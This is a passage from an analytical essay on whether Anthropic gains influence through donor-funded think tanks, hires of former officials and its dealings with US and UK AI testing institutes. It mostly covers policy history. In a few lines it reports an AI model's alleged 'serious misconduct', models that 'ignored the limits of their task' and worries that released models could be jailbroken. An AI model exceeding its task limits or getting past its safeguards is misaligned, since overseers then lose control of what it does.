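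Levine was thinking of start-ups that are content to build weaker models, while Raji was thinking of those that want to catch up with the leaders. Licensing could therefore have protected Anthropic from future rivals, but it would have protected OpenAI and Google just as much. Anthropic's leaked bill of October 2026, which would require the government to go to court to block a model, also suggests that Clark's objection was at least partly sincere.

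This is fairly strong evidence that Open Philanthropy's money did not simply buy support for Anthropic's policies. It is weaker evidence about how closely Matheny scrutinises Anthropic, since he could disagree with the company about licences and still be too ready to believe its safety tests.

### RAND and the executive order of October 2023

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, about two weeks after Politico's article. Section 4 required companies developing very powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and give it the results of their safety tests. The requirement generally applied to models trained using more than 10²⁶ calculations in total, which was more than any model was known to have used at the time.

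RAND certainly had some part in the order, but how large a part is less clear. The Washington Examiner reported that Matheny told an internal meeting that month that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" expected the following week. In a letter to Matheny, Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, noted that a RAND spokesperson had described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz gave more credence to a later Politico report that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts, particularly for section 4.

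Cruz also wrote that the order contained all six recommendations that Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September, only six weeks before the order. If RAND was already helping with the drafts, Alstott may have been recommending measures that he knew the White House was preparing. Officials could also have taken the same ideas from someone else, so the match doesn't prove that the order followed RAND's advice.

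The letter is partisan. Cruz wrongly calls Open Philanthropy, whose money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna, the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI. He also presents the order largely as a plan to censor Americans. Neither point affects the comparison with Alstott's testimony, which anyone can check.

The letter does not identify who proposed the reporting rule or chose the figure of 10²⁶. The rule suited supporters of licensing, because a government can't license training runs it doesn't know about. The largest companies had little reason to oppose it, since seven of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, had already promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their models before release and share information about risks.

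The rule gave Anthropic little advantage over its main rivals. Every company above the threshold had to report, and a company spending tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run could easily afford the paperwork. Smaller developers had nothing to report. The rule also didn't let the government refuse permission, so it couldn't keep newcomers out as a licence might. Anthropic would have found it easy to comply because it already ran safety tests, but OpenAI and Google ran them too.

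Donald Trump revoked the order, including its reporting requirement, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. If anyone had meant the requirement as a favour to Anthropic, it was a small one that lasted less than 15 months.

Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, both worried in Politico that donors would crowd out attention to present harms. Venkatasubramanian thought Congress might get only "one shot" at AI before it lost interest. The executive order, however, also told agencies to protect privacy, reduce algorithmic discrimination and address disruption to jobs, according to the summary in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. Catastrophic risk got a prominent place in the order without pushing those subjects out. Congress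 may well have less room than a president, who can put many subjects into one order.

### The Georgetown records

In *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026), the Washington Examiner added to this story with government records it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The records concern March 2021 to June 2022, when Matheny, CSET's founding director, held senior posts in the Biden White House.

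According to the records, Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring in Ben Buchanan, who directed a CSET project on AI and cybersecurity, to help with AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it every month.

The reimbursement meant that taxpayers rather than a donor paid for Buchanan's work in the White House, which makes this case quite different from Horizon's. Still, Matheny hired him from CSET, the think tank Matheny had founded, and Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of its funding. Officials often hire people they have worked with, and this can narrow the range of advice they get, as the critics of cultural capture would expect.

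The Washington Examiner went further and linked the hire to Anthropic. Buchanan helped design the limits on advanced chip exports to China, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Anthropic wrote to the Trump administration in 2025 urging it to keep the controls. These facts may all be right even if Buchanan's work had nothing to do with the investment or the letter. Open Philanthropy made its first grant to CSET, of $55 million, before the think tank opened in 2019, when Anthropic did not exist. The United States introduced the chip controls in October 2022, more than two years before Anthropic's letter.

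The newspaper conceded that ties to CSET did not mean donors were dictating anyone's opinions, and that donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan said he had followed the law and the ethics rules, and had reported only to Biden and his senior aides. He pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

Chip controls are more likely than the reporting rule to have helped Anthropic, because they make it harder for Chinese companies to compete. But they help every American lab in the same way, and they reduce Nvidia's sales. The Examiner also wrote that the Trump administration rescinded "the rule restricting chip exports", which makes it sound as though the whole policy ended. The rule it withdrew in 2025 was one that Biden had issued that January, and it covered most of the world. The controls on China were older and separate.

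To judge whether Buchanan's advice was independent, it would be more useful to read what he published about chips and China before Anthropic existed than to check who paid whom, since payment records can't settle the question.

### Anthropic's public benefit fund

In all these cases the money came from people who had invested in a lab. Anthropic is now preparing to give away money of its own. On 18 October 2026, a month before listing its shares, it announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The fund would start with 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approved.

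At the listing valuation of $1.5 trillion, 5% is worth $75 billion, more than ten times what Coefficient Giving has directed to all causes since it began. The fund might donate large sums to nonprofits or directly pay particular groups of people, such as workers affected by AI, the example Anthropic gave.

The fund's share could also grow. The board may add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline that Anthropic has not disclosed. It is not clear whether each 50% rise is measured from the original baseline or from the previous step. If the company's value tripled from the baseline, the first method would give four steps and take the fund to 13%, while the second would give two and take it to 9%. Anyone who hopes for the fund's money has reason to want Anthropic's value to rise, because the fund's shares would be worth more and it might hold more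 of them.

Anthropic's founders and employees have pledged much more. Together with the fund, their pledges would give roughly 20% of the company's shares to public benefit, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Those shares would be worth about $300 billion at the listing price. The fund and the founders account for about $187 billion of that. The rest, over $100 billion, would come from employees' donations and the company's matching programme, in which about half the staff take part. Those employees will have their own views about AI policy and may be much freer than a company fund to act on them.

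Anthropic has already committed $200 million to outside research on how to respond to AI's economic effects and given $20 million to Public First Action, a political group. Little public information is available so far about grants to think tanks or other policy groups from the new fund or from employees' shares. The fund has named no recipients, and many employees' shares are still mostly locked up.

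Anthropic would own the new fund outright, so a think tank that took its money would depend on the company more directly than RAND or CSET did. Coefficient Giving, which funded both, has many interests besides Anthropic, and Moskovitz now says openly that the company should slow down. If an analyst at a think tank supported by the new fund found a serious error in one of Anthropic's safety reports, they would have to publish the finding knowing that an Anthropic subsidiary might decide on next year's budget.

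Like Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation plans to give on this scale. It said in March 2026 that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in areas including medical research, jobs and AI resilience, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). A think tank could take money from both companies, which might make it less critical of the whole industry without making it favor either lab.

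Much about Anthropic's fund is still undecided. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reported that the companies had not settled how their plans would work, how transparent they would be or who would choose the beneficiaries. Anthropic has promised to publish more about the fund's governance and the valuation steps in the coming months, along with a public benefit report. The fund will be a limited liability company, which gives some cause for concern because such a company has to disclose less than a charitable foundation does. Brian Mittendorf, chair of the accounting department at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that payments outside conventional charity could make the public benefit harder to judge.

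If Anthropic published every grant with its date and amount, researchers could at least compare what think tanks wrote about the company before and after receiving its money. Grantees would also have less to fear from publishing unfavorable findings if an independent board chose the recipients and committed the money for several years at a time.

Anthropic does not allow any of the shares in the fund to go towards lobbying or political giving. But think tank research is usually neither, nor is the salary of an expert on loan to a Senate office. Under the rule as worded, the fund could pay for fellowships like Horizon's.

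## Do officials who join the labs give them an advantage?

Fellowships like Horizon's bring AI specialists into government. AI companies have also hired former White House staff, the chair of a British research agency and a former prime minister.

### Three ways a move could help a lab

Suppose an official buys software for a government department and then joins Anthropic. She may have favoured the company while in government because she hoped to work there, as patent examiners seem to have done with their future employers. To check this, a researcher would compare her decisions about Anthropic with those about OpenAI and Google, and see whether she treated Anthropic more favourably once she began to think about leaving. The researcher would also need to know when she first discussed a job, which could be months before she told her department.

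Once she is at Anthropic, she can use her contacts and what she knows, such as which budgets are about to grow. If this helps, the company should start to win more meetings and contracts from her old department than from departments where it has hired nobody. Her contacts should also become less valuable when the people she knows leave office, as happened to lobbyists with ties to senators who left.

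Her old colleagues may also trust her. An official who would ask OpenAI for the data behind a safety claim might accept the same claim from Anthropic because a friend is making it. This comes closest to deference. The best evidence would be the department's correspondence with both companies before and after her move.

The usual remedy is to ban former officials from lobbying temporarily. This limits their use of contacts and friendships, but it comes too late to prevent favours they did before leaving.

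### The count of Biden officials

The Revolving Door Project, an American watchdog group, has identified over 100 former senior Biden administration officials who now work in the AI industry. Its report *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) lists 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic, nine at Meta and three at the defence contractor Palantir as of August 2026. Anthropic's 14 include Joel Meyer, who set up the Department of Homeland Security's first AI task force and now runs the company's work with federal civilian agencies. Three others, Tarun Chhabra, Benjamin Della Rocca and Kristine Lee, came from the National Security Council.

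The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed 98 people nine days earlier and explained the group's method. Researchers searched for former executive branch employees who now worked for AI companies or sat on their boards. They judged seniority by job title and scope of work, and checked careers against professional biographies and government records. They defined the industry broadly, including chipmakers, lobbying groups, consultancies with AI clients and venture capital firms that invest prominently in AI. This raises the total but doesn't affect the figures for individual labs.

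A search like this probably finds more people at famous companies, where reporters and LinkedIn users pay attention to new hires. It also doesn't count the senior Biden officials who went to banks, law firms or universities, so it can't show whether AI companies took an unusual share. And it covers only Biden's staff, not people who worked only for Trump.

The Revolving Door Project says openly that it wants to keep these people out of senior posts in a future Democratic administration. That gives it a reason to find as many as possible, though anyone can check the names, and it invites corrections. It concedes that Trump's cuts may have pushed some career officials out of government, but says they could have found work outside AI. It is as hostile to Anthropic as to OpenAI, and writes that Anthropic, despite its image as the ethical alternative, "is anything but." However, it identifies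 no decision that any of the 14 made in office to help Anthropic.

The raw counts also are not adjusted for company size. OpenAI has hired about 1.6 times as many Biden officials as Anthropic, so Anthropic has hired more per employee if OpenAI's workforce is more than 1.6 times as large. Meta employs tens of thousands of people, so its rate is far lower than either company's.

Most employees, however, are not in jobs that a former official would apply for, so the size of the policy team is a better yardstick. Anthropic told The Stack in September 2026 that its policy and global affairs team had 70 people. If all 14 Biden officials worked there, they would make up a fifth of it. That is a large share, but the team's job is to deal with governments. Without the same figure for OpenAI, we can't tell which company relies more on Biden's former staff. The gap between the two labs may also be due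 to chance. If 36 officials had each chosen a lab by coin toss, the split would be at least as uneven as 22 to 14 about a quarter of the time.

### Whether officials come for the safety or the money

Anthropic has hired fewer Biden officials than OpenAI, even though OpenAI lost much of its reputation for safety in 2024. This suggests that Anthropic's own reputation for safety isn't the main attraction. Pay alone doesn't explain the counts well either, since Google, Microsoft and Amazon can all afford former officials and none of them has hired more than Meta, which has hired nine.

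OpenAI and Anthropic could offer shares that might multiply in value, which the older companies could not. They were also probably still building their Washington teams when Biden's staff needed jobs in January 2025, while Google and Microsoft had built theirs years earlier. Either difference would explain the pattern even if no official cared much about safety.

In Britain, too, political figures have gone to several companies. The former chancellor George Osborne joined OpenAI, and Rishi Sunak advises both Microsoft and Anthropic, according to City AM's *Why Westminster’s finest keep ending up on Big Tech’s payroll*. Sunak gives his Anthropic fee to charity, so he probably didn't take the job for the fee, but his work for Microsoft suggests he wasn't looking only for a safety-focused lab.

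People who join Anthropic talk about its mission. Matt Clifford, who joined in September 2026, said the company took seriously people's wish for a say in how their societies use AI. But new employees praise almost any employer. Data on which lab officials chose when they had offers from both, and how much pay they gave up, would be more informative, but nobody appears to have published any.

An official who wanted to work in AI, but didn't mind at which lab, would have had at least as much reason to please OpenAI as Anthropic, since OpenAI was hiring more officials.

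### Hires that annoyed the Trump administration

Biden's political appointees lost their jobs when Trump took office on 20 January 2025, as did most of their friends in the White House. This left them in much the same position as a lobbyist whose senator has just left office. Anthropic hired several of them in the following months, so it probably didn't hire them mainly for their connections to people in power. It may have wanted their knowledge of how agencies work, their contacts among career officials, or connections that would be useful under the next Democratic president.

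The hires seem to have worsened relations with the Trump administration. Two people familiar with the situation told The Information that the hires had "aggravated" people there who worked on AI. In June 2025, after months of searching, Anthropic was close to giving its top government relations job to a Republican. It then called off the hire and promoted Sarah Heck, who had worked in the Obama administration. That decision suggests Anthropic cared about more than influence in Trump's Washington.

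This evidence comes from two anonymous people, and the administration had other reasons to be annoyed with Anthropic. The company opposed a proposed ban on state AI laws, and by October David Sacks was accusing it of fear-mongering. OpenAI later hired more Biden officials than Anthropic did, yet the Pentagon never blacklisted OpenAI. So the hires were probably an irritant rather than the main cause of Anthropic's trouble.

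Anthropic has since looked for Republican contacts. In February 2026 it added Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term, to its board (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term*, 2026). Liddell can't have favoured Anthropic while in the White House, because that term ended in January 2021, when the company's founders had only just left OpenAI. As Anthropic pointed out, he had also been chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, which made him an obvious candidate for a large company's board. But the company was clearly paying for Republican access elsewhere. According to the Revolving Door Project, Anthropic spent $1.54 million on outside lobbyists in the first half of 2026, including Ballard Partners, a firm with links to Trump. In May it also gave $250,000 to the Republican Attorneys General Association.

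Anthropic and the government still clashed repeatedly. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic sued. The administration later imposed export controls on the company's two most advanced models and lifted them after about three weeks, once Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*.

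Contacts may have helped in ways outsiders can't see. Without Liddell or the lobbyists, the export controls might have lasted three months. But a government that blacklists a company and then restricts its best products is not deferring to it. It will be easier to judge how much the Biden officials' contacts help if a Democrat wins the presidency, and OpenAI has hired more of these officials.

### Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's three roles

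Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who worked in Obama's White House, is Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer and is in charge of its relations with governments. He took the job after leading the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a large think tank, until July 2026. His friend Oren Cass, founder of the conservative think tank American Compass, told Reuters that Cuéllar would be "open-minded" about the Trump administration's positions. A well-connected executive brings a company endorsements like this, although Cass was vouching for Cuéllar and not for Anthropic's safety tests.

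The most obvious place to look for a past favour is probably California's AI safety law, SB 53. Cuéllar co-led a 2025 study that helped to shape it, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. The law protects whistleblowers and requires AI developers with high revenue to report on their safety standards and on incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It also covers OpenAI and Google, and the fines are as small for them as for Anthropic. There is no evidence that Cuéllar was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time.

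Anthropic (2026) announced on 21 January that he had joined its Long-Term Benefit Trust while he was still president of Carnegie, whose scholars write about AI policy. For about six months, a Carnegie researcher who wanted to criticise Anthropic would have known that her own president was one of the company's trustees. RAND's staff had been in the same position when their head, Jason Matheny, was a trustee. Nobody has shown that either think tank softened its work.

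Cuéllar then left the Trust to work for Anthropic, the company it oversees, where he now reports to Daniela Amodei, one of its executives. Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but a trustee who might later get a senior job there has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives. Anthropic mentioned no waiting period when it announced the move. Requiring trustees to wait a year or two before taking a job at the company would largely remove this concern.

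### Rishi Sunak's conditions

Rishi Sunak became a part-time senior adviser to Anthropic in 2025, a little over a year after leaving office as Britain's prime minister. He first had to consult the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which advised former ministers on whether and how they could take outside jobs. In its *Business Appointment Application* (2025), the committee considered separately whether the job could be a reward for something he did in office, whether he had inside information and whether he could give the company unfair access to government.

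The committee found no sign of a reward. Sunak had never met one-to-one with Anthropic, though Dario Amodei attended a Downing Street roundtable with him in May 2023, as did the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about Anthropic. Sunak had launched the government's AI Safety Institute and held the first AI safety summit, and the committee accepted that some of his policies could be seen as helping a company like Anthropic, but they applied to the whole sector.

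The committee worried more about access. It thought that if Sunak contacted the government on Anthropic's behalf for any reason, people would see it as lobbying. So for two years after leaving office, he could not lobby the government for Anthropic, use his contacts to help the company, initiate contact with the government on its behalf or advise it on government contracts. He could advise Anthropic only on strategy, economics and geopolitics, and could never use confidential information from his time in office.

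These rules were less strict in practice than they appeared. The two years began when Sunak left office in July 2024, so the time-limited conditions applied to his Anthropic job for only about 10 months and had ended by August 2026. As an MP, he is still subject to Parliament's separate ban on paid lobbying. The committee also relied on what Sunak, Anthropic and the Cabinet Office told it. The Cabinet Office knew of no favour, which is mildly reassuring, but nobody did the kind of comparison that could have detected one.

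Sunak's former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, had joined Anthropic's external affairs team a few months earlier. ACOBA gave him similar advice in May 2025, in a letter also called *Business Appointment Application* (2025). He had attended the same roundtable as an observer and said he hadn't spoken. He got the job by answering an advertisement, which made it look less like a reward. For two years after leaving government, he could not deal with the British government on Anthropic's behalf unless the government made contact first. He also could not lobby people he had met through his Downing Street job, including in other governments, to win business for the company.

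### Matt Clifford and ARIA

Clifford's case was more awkward because he planned to keep a public post while working for Anthropic. He had chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science, since July 2022. He had also advised Prime Minister Keir Starmer and written the government's AI action plan, which led to a £500 million fund for British AI, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*.

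The science minister described the government's response to Clifford's move in a letter to a parliamentary committee on 18 September (McDonald, 2026). Officials learned on 31 July that Clifford intended to join Anthropic. They assessed whether he could continue as chair of ARIA, and in August the department's most senior civil servant agreed to safeguards. Clifford would stand aside from decisions that could be considered to benefit Anthropic, and the company was not to gain from anything he learned there.

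The public heard about the job only on 2 September. Clifford was to be Anthropic's managing director of international affairs, in charge of its work with governments outside North America, and would report to Cuéllar. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict* that the company defended the arrangement that day by saying that ARIA's executives, not its chair, decided on procurement and spending within programmes. That division of authority reduced the risk of a direct favour but did little to limit Clifford's access to information, since a chair can learn a great deal from papers he has no vote on.

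Two days later, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called it a "clear conflict of interest" in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). She asked how officials had assessed the conflict, what would prevent commercially valuable information from leaking, and whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal to resolve.

Clifford decided to resign on 6 September and announced it the next day. He said he didn't want his new job to distract from ARIA's work, but *The Guardian* reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, observed that the same facts fit both versions. Onwurah called the decision right but said that "important questions remain" (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*).

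Clifford agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor, under five new rules. He had to stand aside from any decision about the wider AI sector that might disproportionately benefit Anthropic, and keep what he learned at ARIA from being used to the company's advantage. ARIA could not enter any partnership with Anthropic during those two months. Clifford could not use his position to promote Anthropic or help it raise money, and he had to report any public stance it took that might conflict with his duties. ARIA had to tell the department every fortnight how it was applying the rules.

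The total ban on partnerships was an improvement on a recusal rule alone, under which Clifford's colleagues might have approved a deal with his employer and might have been influenced by their connection to him. But the minister described no restrictions on lobbying after 6 November, though other rules may apply to Clifford. Sunak still faced a ban on lobbying the British government more than a year after leaving office, whereas Clifford had only just left a public body and his new job was to deal with governments.

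Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, had asked six more questions on 7 September in the committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026). He asked when Clifford had told the government about the job and whether ministers would publish the assessments behind their decision. McDonald's letter to Onwurah gave the date Clifford told the government and summarised the safeguards, but did not include the assessments. McDonald had asked officials to look at ways to strengthen the department's conflict-of-interest rules. He did not answer Onwurah's question about when a conflict is too serious for recusal to resolve.

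Nobody has identified a decision by Clifford or ARIA that favoured Anthropic. The MPs asked about the process and did not accuse him of a particular favour. A search for such a decision would need to start before 31 July, because officials learned that day of a plan he had already made, and McDonald did not say when the talks with Anthropic began. It would also need to cover his time as an adviser. The government signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic in February 2025, a month after it published Clifford's action plan. The timing is a reason to ask whether he had any part in the agreement, but it doesn't show that he did.

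Critics have a stronger argument about the contacts and confidential information Clifford takes with him. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI* (2026) argues that British start-ups will now compete for government contracts with a lobbyist who has every important official's phone number. The article also points out that ARIA's chair can see confidential information about companies that Anthropic might want to buy, and that Anthropic bought at least four start-ups in 2026. It is a polemic, and it wrongly says that Clifford would stay at ARIA for six months. But the concern is reasonable and testable. If Anthropic buys an ARIA-funded company, or wins a contract that one was competing for, the government could check what Clifford had seen.

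It is too early to know whether his former colleagues in government will trust Anthropic more. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that, a week after hiring him, the company declined to submit its latest model to UK AISI for testing. How officials respond to such refusals will be a good indication.

Parliament has not become easier on the labs. In November 2026 Byrne asked Anthropic for the full version of a report by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* because the missing passages could help other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the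 same day, in a letter with the same title, that the refusal reinforced concerns about companies putting competition before public safety. He asked Anthropic to give his committee the full report in confidence by 11 December.

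## Have government testing institutes gone easy on the labs they recruit from?

Byrne's committee could only ask Anthropic for METR's report. Government testers can usually use the model itself, but they also need the company's consent. Some of them have worked for a lab or will later.

### What the institutes need from the labs

AI companies normally use filters to block dangerous requests to their models. UK AISI can switch these off because it is a "trusted testing partner", according to its *Incident Report* of 4 August 2026. The institute's researchers have also read the full reasoning that models from Anthropic and OpenAI write out before they act. Without these privileges, they could test little more than the public can.

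A company can withdraw a tester's privileges. Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to UK AISI in September 2026, about a month after the *Incident Report* described serious misconduct by Claude Mythos 5. Nobody has shown the two events were connected, but a tester who noticed their order might well word the next report more cautiously.

The institutes also need staff who know how the labs build and test models. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming the British institute's chief scientist, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. If testers go easy on former colleagues, these two would favour Anthropic's rivals. A count of where all the testers worked before and after their time at the institutes would be more useful than a few senior names, but nobody appears to have published one.

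### Paul Christiano and Elizabeth Kelly

Paul Christiano is the clearest American example of an official with ties to Anthropic. In April 2024 the Commerce Department made him head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, where his job was to design and run tests of the most advanced models, including Anthropic's. He had once shared a house with Dario Amodei, and he was one of the first five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company. He left the trust that April to take the government post.

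VentureBeat reported in March 2024, citing anonymous sources, that some staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the institute's parent agency, were threatening to resign over his appointment. They feared that his links to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity.

Christiano was also very well qualified. He had led OpenAI's work on making language models follow people's intentions, and he founded the research group from which METR grew. NIST would have struggled to find anyone with similar experience and no friends at a leading lab. The staff's objection was still reasonable, because someone who is good at testing models may still favor some labs over others.

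Elizabeth Kelly moved in the other direction, from government to a lab. She directed the American institute when it signed its first testing agreements in August 2024, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic, where she took charge of getting Claude into areas such as education and health. The institute signed with OpenAI on the same day as with Anthropic, so the agreements are poor evidence that she favoured her future employer, even though her move resembles that of a patent examiner who joins a firm whose applications she used to approve. As a Biden appointee, she also had a good reason to look for work, because Trump had just taken office when she left.

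Nobody has identified a test result that either of them softened. Outsiders would struggle to do so, because a director can influence a report by choosing what to test, and readers see only the tests that the institute ran.

### Collin Burns's four days at CAISI

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run CAISI. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk a month earlier.

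*The Washington Post* reported that Burns started work on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday because officials were concerned that he had worked at Anthropic. The *Post*'s sources spoke anonymously about private conversations, according to Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). According to MeriTalk, which covers government technology, the *Post* reported that the White House acted once it realised where Burns used to work. Someone in the government very likely knew already, since Anthropic was his most recent employer. Perhaps the Commerce Department knew and hadn't told the White House.

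The Commerce Department gave a different account to the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department had selected Chris Fall while Burns was still going through onboarding. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. An official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

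These accounts could both be true. Someone in the first week of a job is usually still being onboarded, and the White House could have told the department to find another director. The department praised Fall's scientific leadership, but in its published remarks it didn't explain what was wrong with Burns or deny that Anthropic was the reason. The *Post*'s explanation is therefore more informative, and it fits the administration's quarrel with the company, but it relies on anonymous sources whose motives readers don't know.

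People who worry about the revolving door can point out that the department was ready to put a recent Anthropic employee in charge of testing Anthropic's models. The usual safeguards would have required Burns to sell any shares he held and recuse himself from decisions about the company. Recusal would have worked badly here, because CAISI tests the models of only a few leading American labs and its director could hardly avoid decisions about one of them.

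But if the *Post* is right, the White House did the opposite of deferring. Burns would have tested OpenAI's models too, yet the reported objection was only to his time at Anthropic, which suggests that officials cared more about the political dispute than about conflicts of interest in general. An ambitious tester at CAISI could reasonably conclude that ties to Anthropic hurt a government career, and that might bias the tester against the company.

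### Why there is so little American evidence

One way to check whether CAISI favours Anthropic is to compare its reports on Claude with its reports on OpenAI's models. That became much harder in June 2026. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. A week later, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. National cyber director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026).

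Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected. In a letter of 26 June, he asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible, because open findings help other researchers (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

CAISI still published some of its work. In July, it and UK AISI released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive hacking. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, cited the assessment in an August letter to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). The letter also asked Lutnick to explain reports that CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with technology companies. Those documents would have helped outsiders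 see what CAISI had promised Anthropic and OpenAI.

All the CAISI evaluations that Budd and Khanna cite are of Chinese models. DeepSeek and Moonshot compete with every American lab, so we can't tell from criticism of them in these reports whether the institute treats Anthropic more gently than OpenAI.

CAISI's leadership has changed too quickly for anyone to judge a director by results. Fall resigned in July, three months after replacing Burns, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily. A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. In April, though, the department had called Fall simply "the next Director" and said he would bring the leadership America needed.

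If CAISI now publishes nothing critical of Anthropic, its testers could be deferring to the company, or they could have found serious faults and described them in a classified report. Neither the institute's critics nor its defenders can check which explanation is right.

### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. The administration lifted the controls about three weeks later. Few governments have done anything as damaging to an AI company's business, so the episode seems to be strong evidence that Washington does not defer to Anthropic.

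A phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent appears to have prompted the decision. Axios' *They screwed us* reported that Jassy called on the Thursday to say that users might be able to jailbreak the models, that is, get past the safeguards that stop them from giving dangerous help. The government imposed the controls the following night. Amazon is a large shareholder in Anthropic, so this is also a case of an investor causing serious trouble for a company it partly owns. But Amazon sells its own AI models, so its motives may have been mixed.

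The two sides disagree about nearly everything else. An administration official said Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible but released the model anyway. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved the release of Fable. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said the company had at first refused to act on Amazon's warning, which a source close to Anthropic denied. The White House was already annoyed because, it said, an entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had gained access to Mythos.

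The government never published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the order's breadth unprecedented and said it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic. The company said that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too. If that was true, the administration was harder on Anthropic than on its rivals for the same fault, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the order or the evidence behind it.

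This is weak evidence about the testers. Axios described old grievances, a clash of personalities, and a call between a chief executive and a cabinet member, but mentioned no CAISI test. Political officials could have acted as they did whether CAISI's staff had warned about jailbreaks for weeks or had taken Anthropic's assurances on trust.

The same officials also changed their minds quickly. On 1 September Lutnick told Axios "we trust Anthropic", because the company had "done what we asked", according to *gpt 6 astra goes critical and openai keeps the key* (2026), a blog post on that week's AI news. Two days later, a senior Pentagon official said Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk. Lutnick's remark comes closer to deference than anything the government said in June, but the reason he gave was the company's obedience, which doesn't show that its model is safe.

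### Britain's agreement with Anthropic

Better evidence comes from Britain, where the testers have kept publishing, though Britain also has an obvious potential conflict of interest. In February 2025 the government announced that it would work with Anthropic on using AI in public services and scientific research. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reported that this was the government's first such partnership. The government would look for ways to use Claude in its agencies and draw on Anthropic's data about how people use AI at work. Neither side mentioned any money.

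The government renamed the AI Safety Institute on the same day. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, was responsible for both the department that wanted Anthropic's help and the institute that tested the company's models. A report that Claude was dangerous would have embarrassed his department as well as Anthropic.

The agreement was not exclusive, and the government signed a similar one with OpenAI that July. So if ministers wanted the testers to protect a commercial partner, they would soon have had the same reason to protect OpenAI. Meyer also thought the renamed institute seemed to have stopped focusing on the possibility of AI running out of control. If so, the change would have suited every leading lab, but it didn't last. By 2026 some of the institute's most critical work was about models that ignored the limits of their task.

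### UK AISI's reports on Mythos 5

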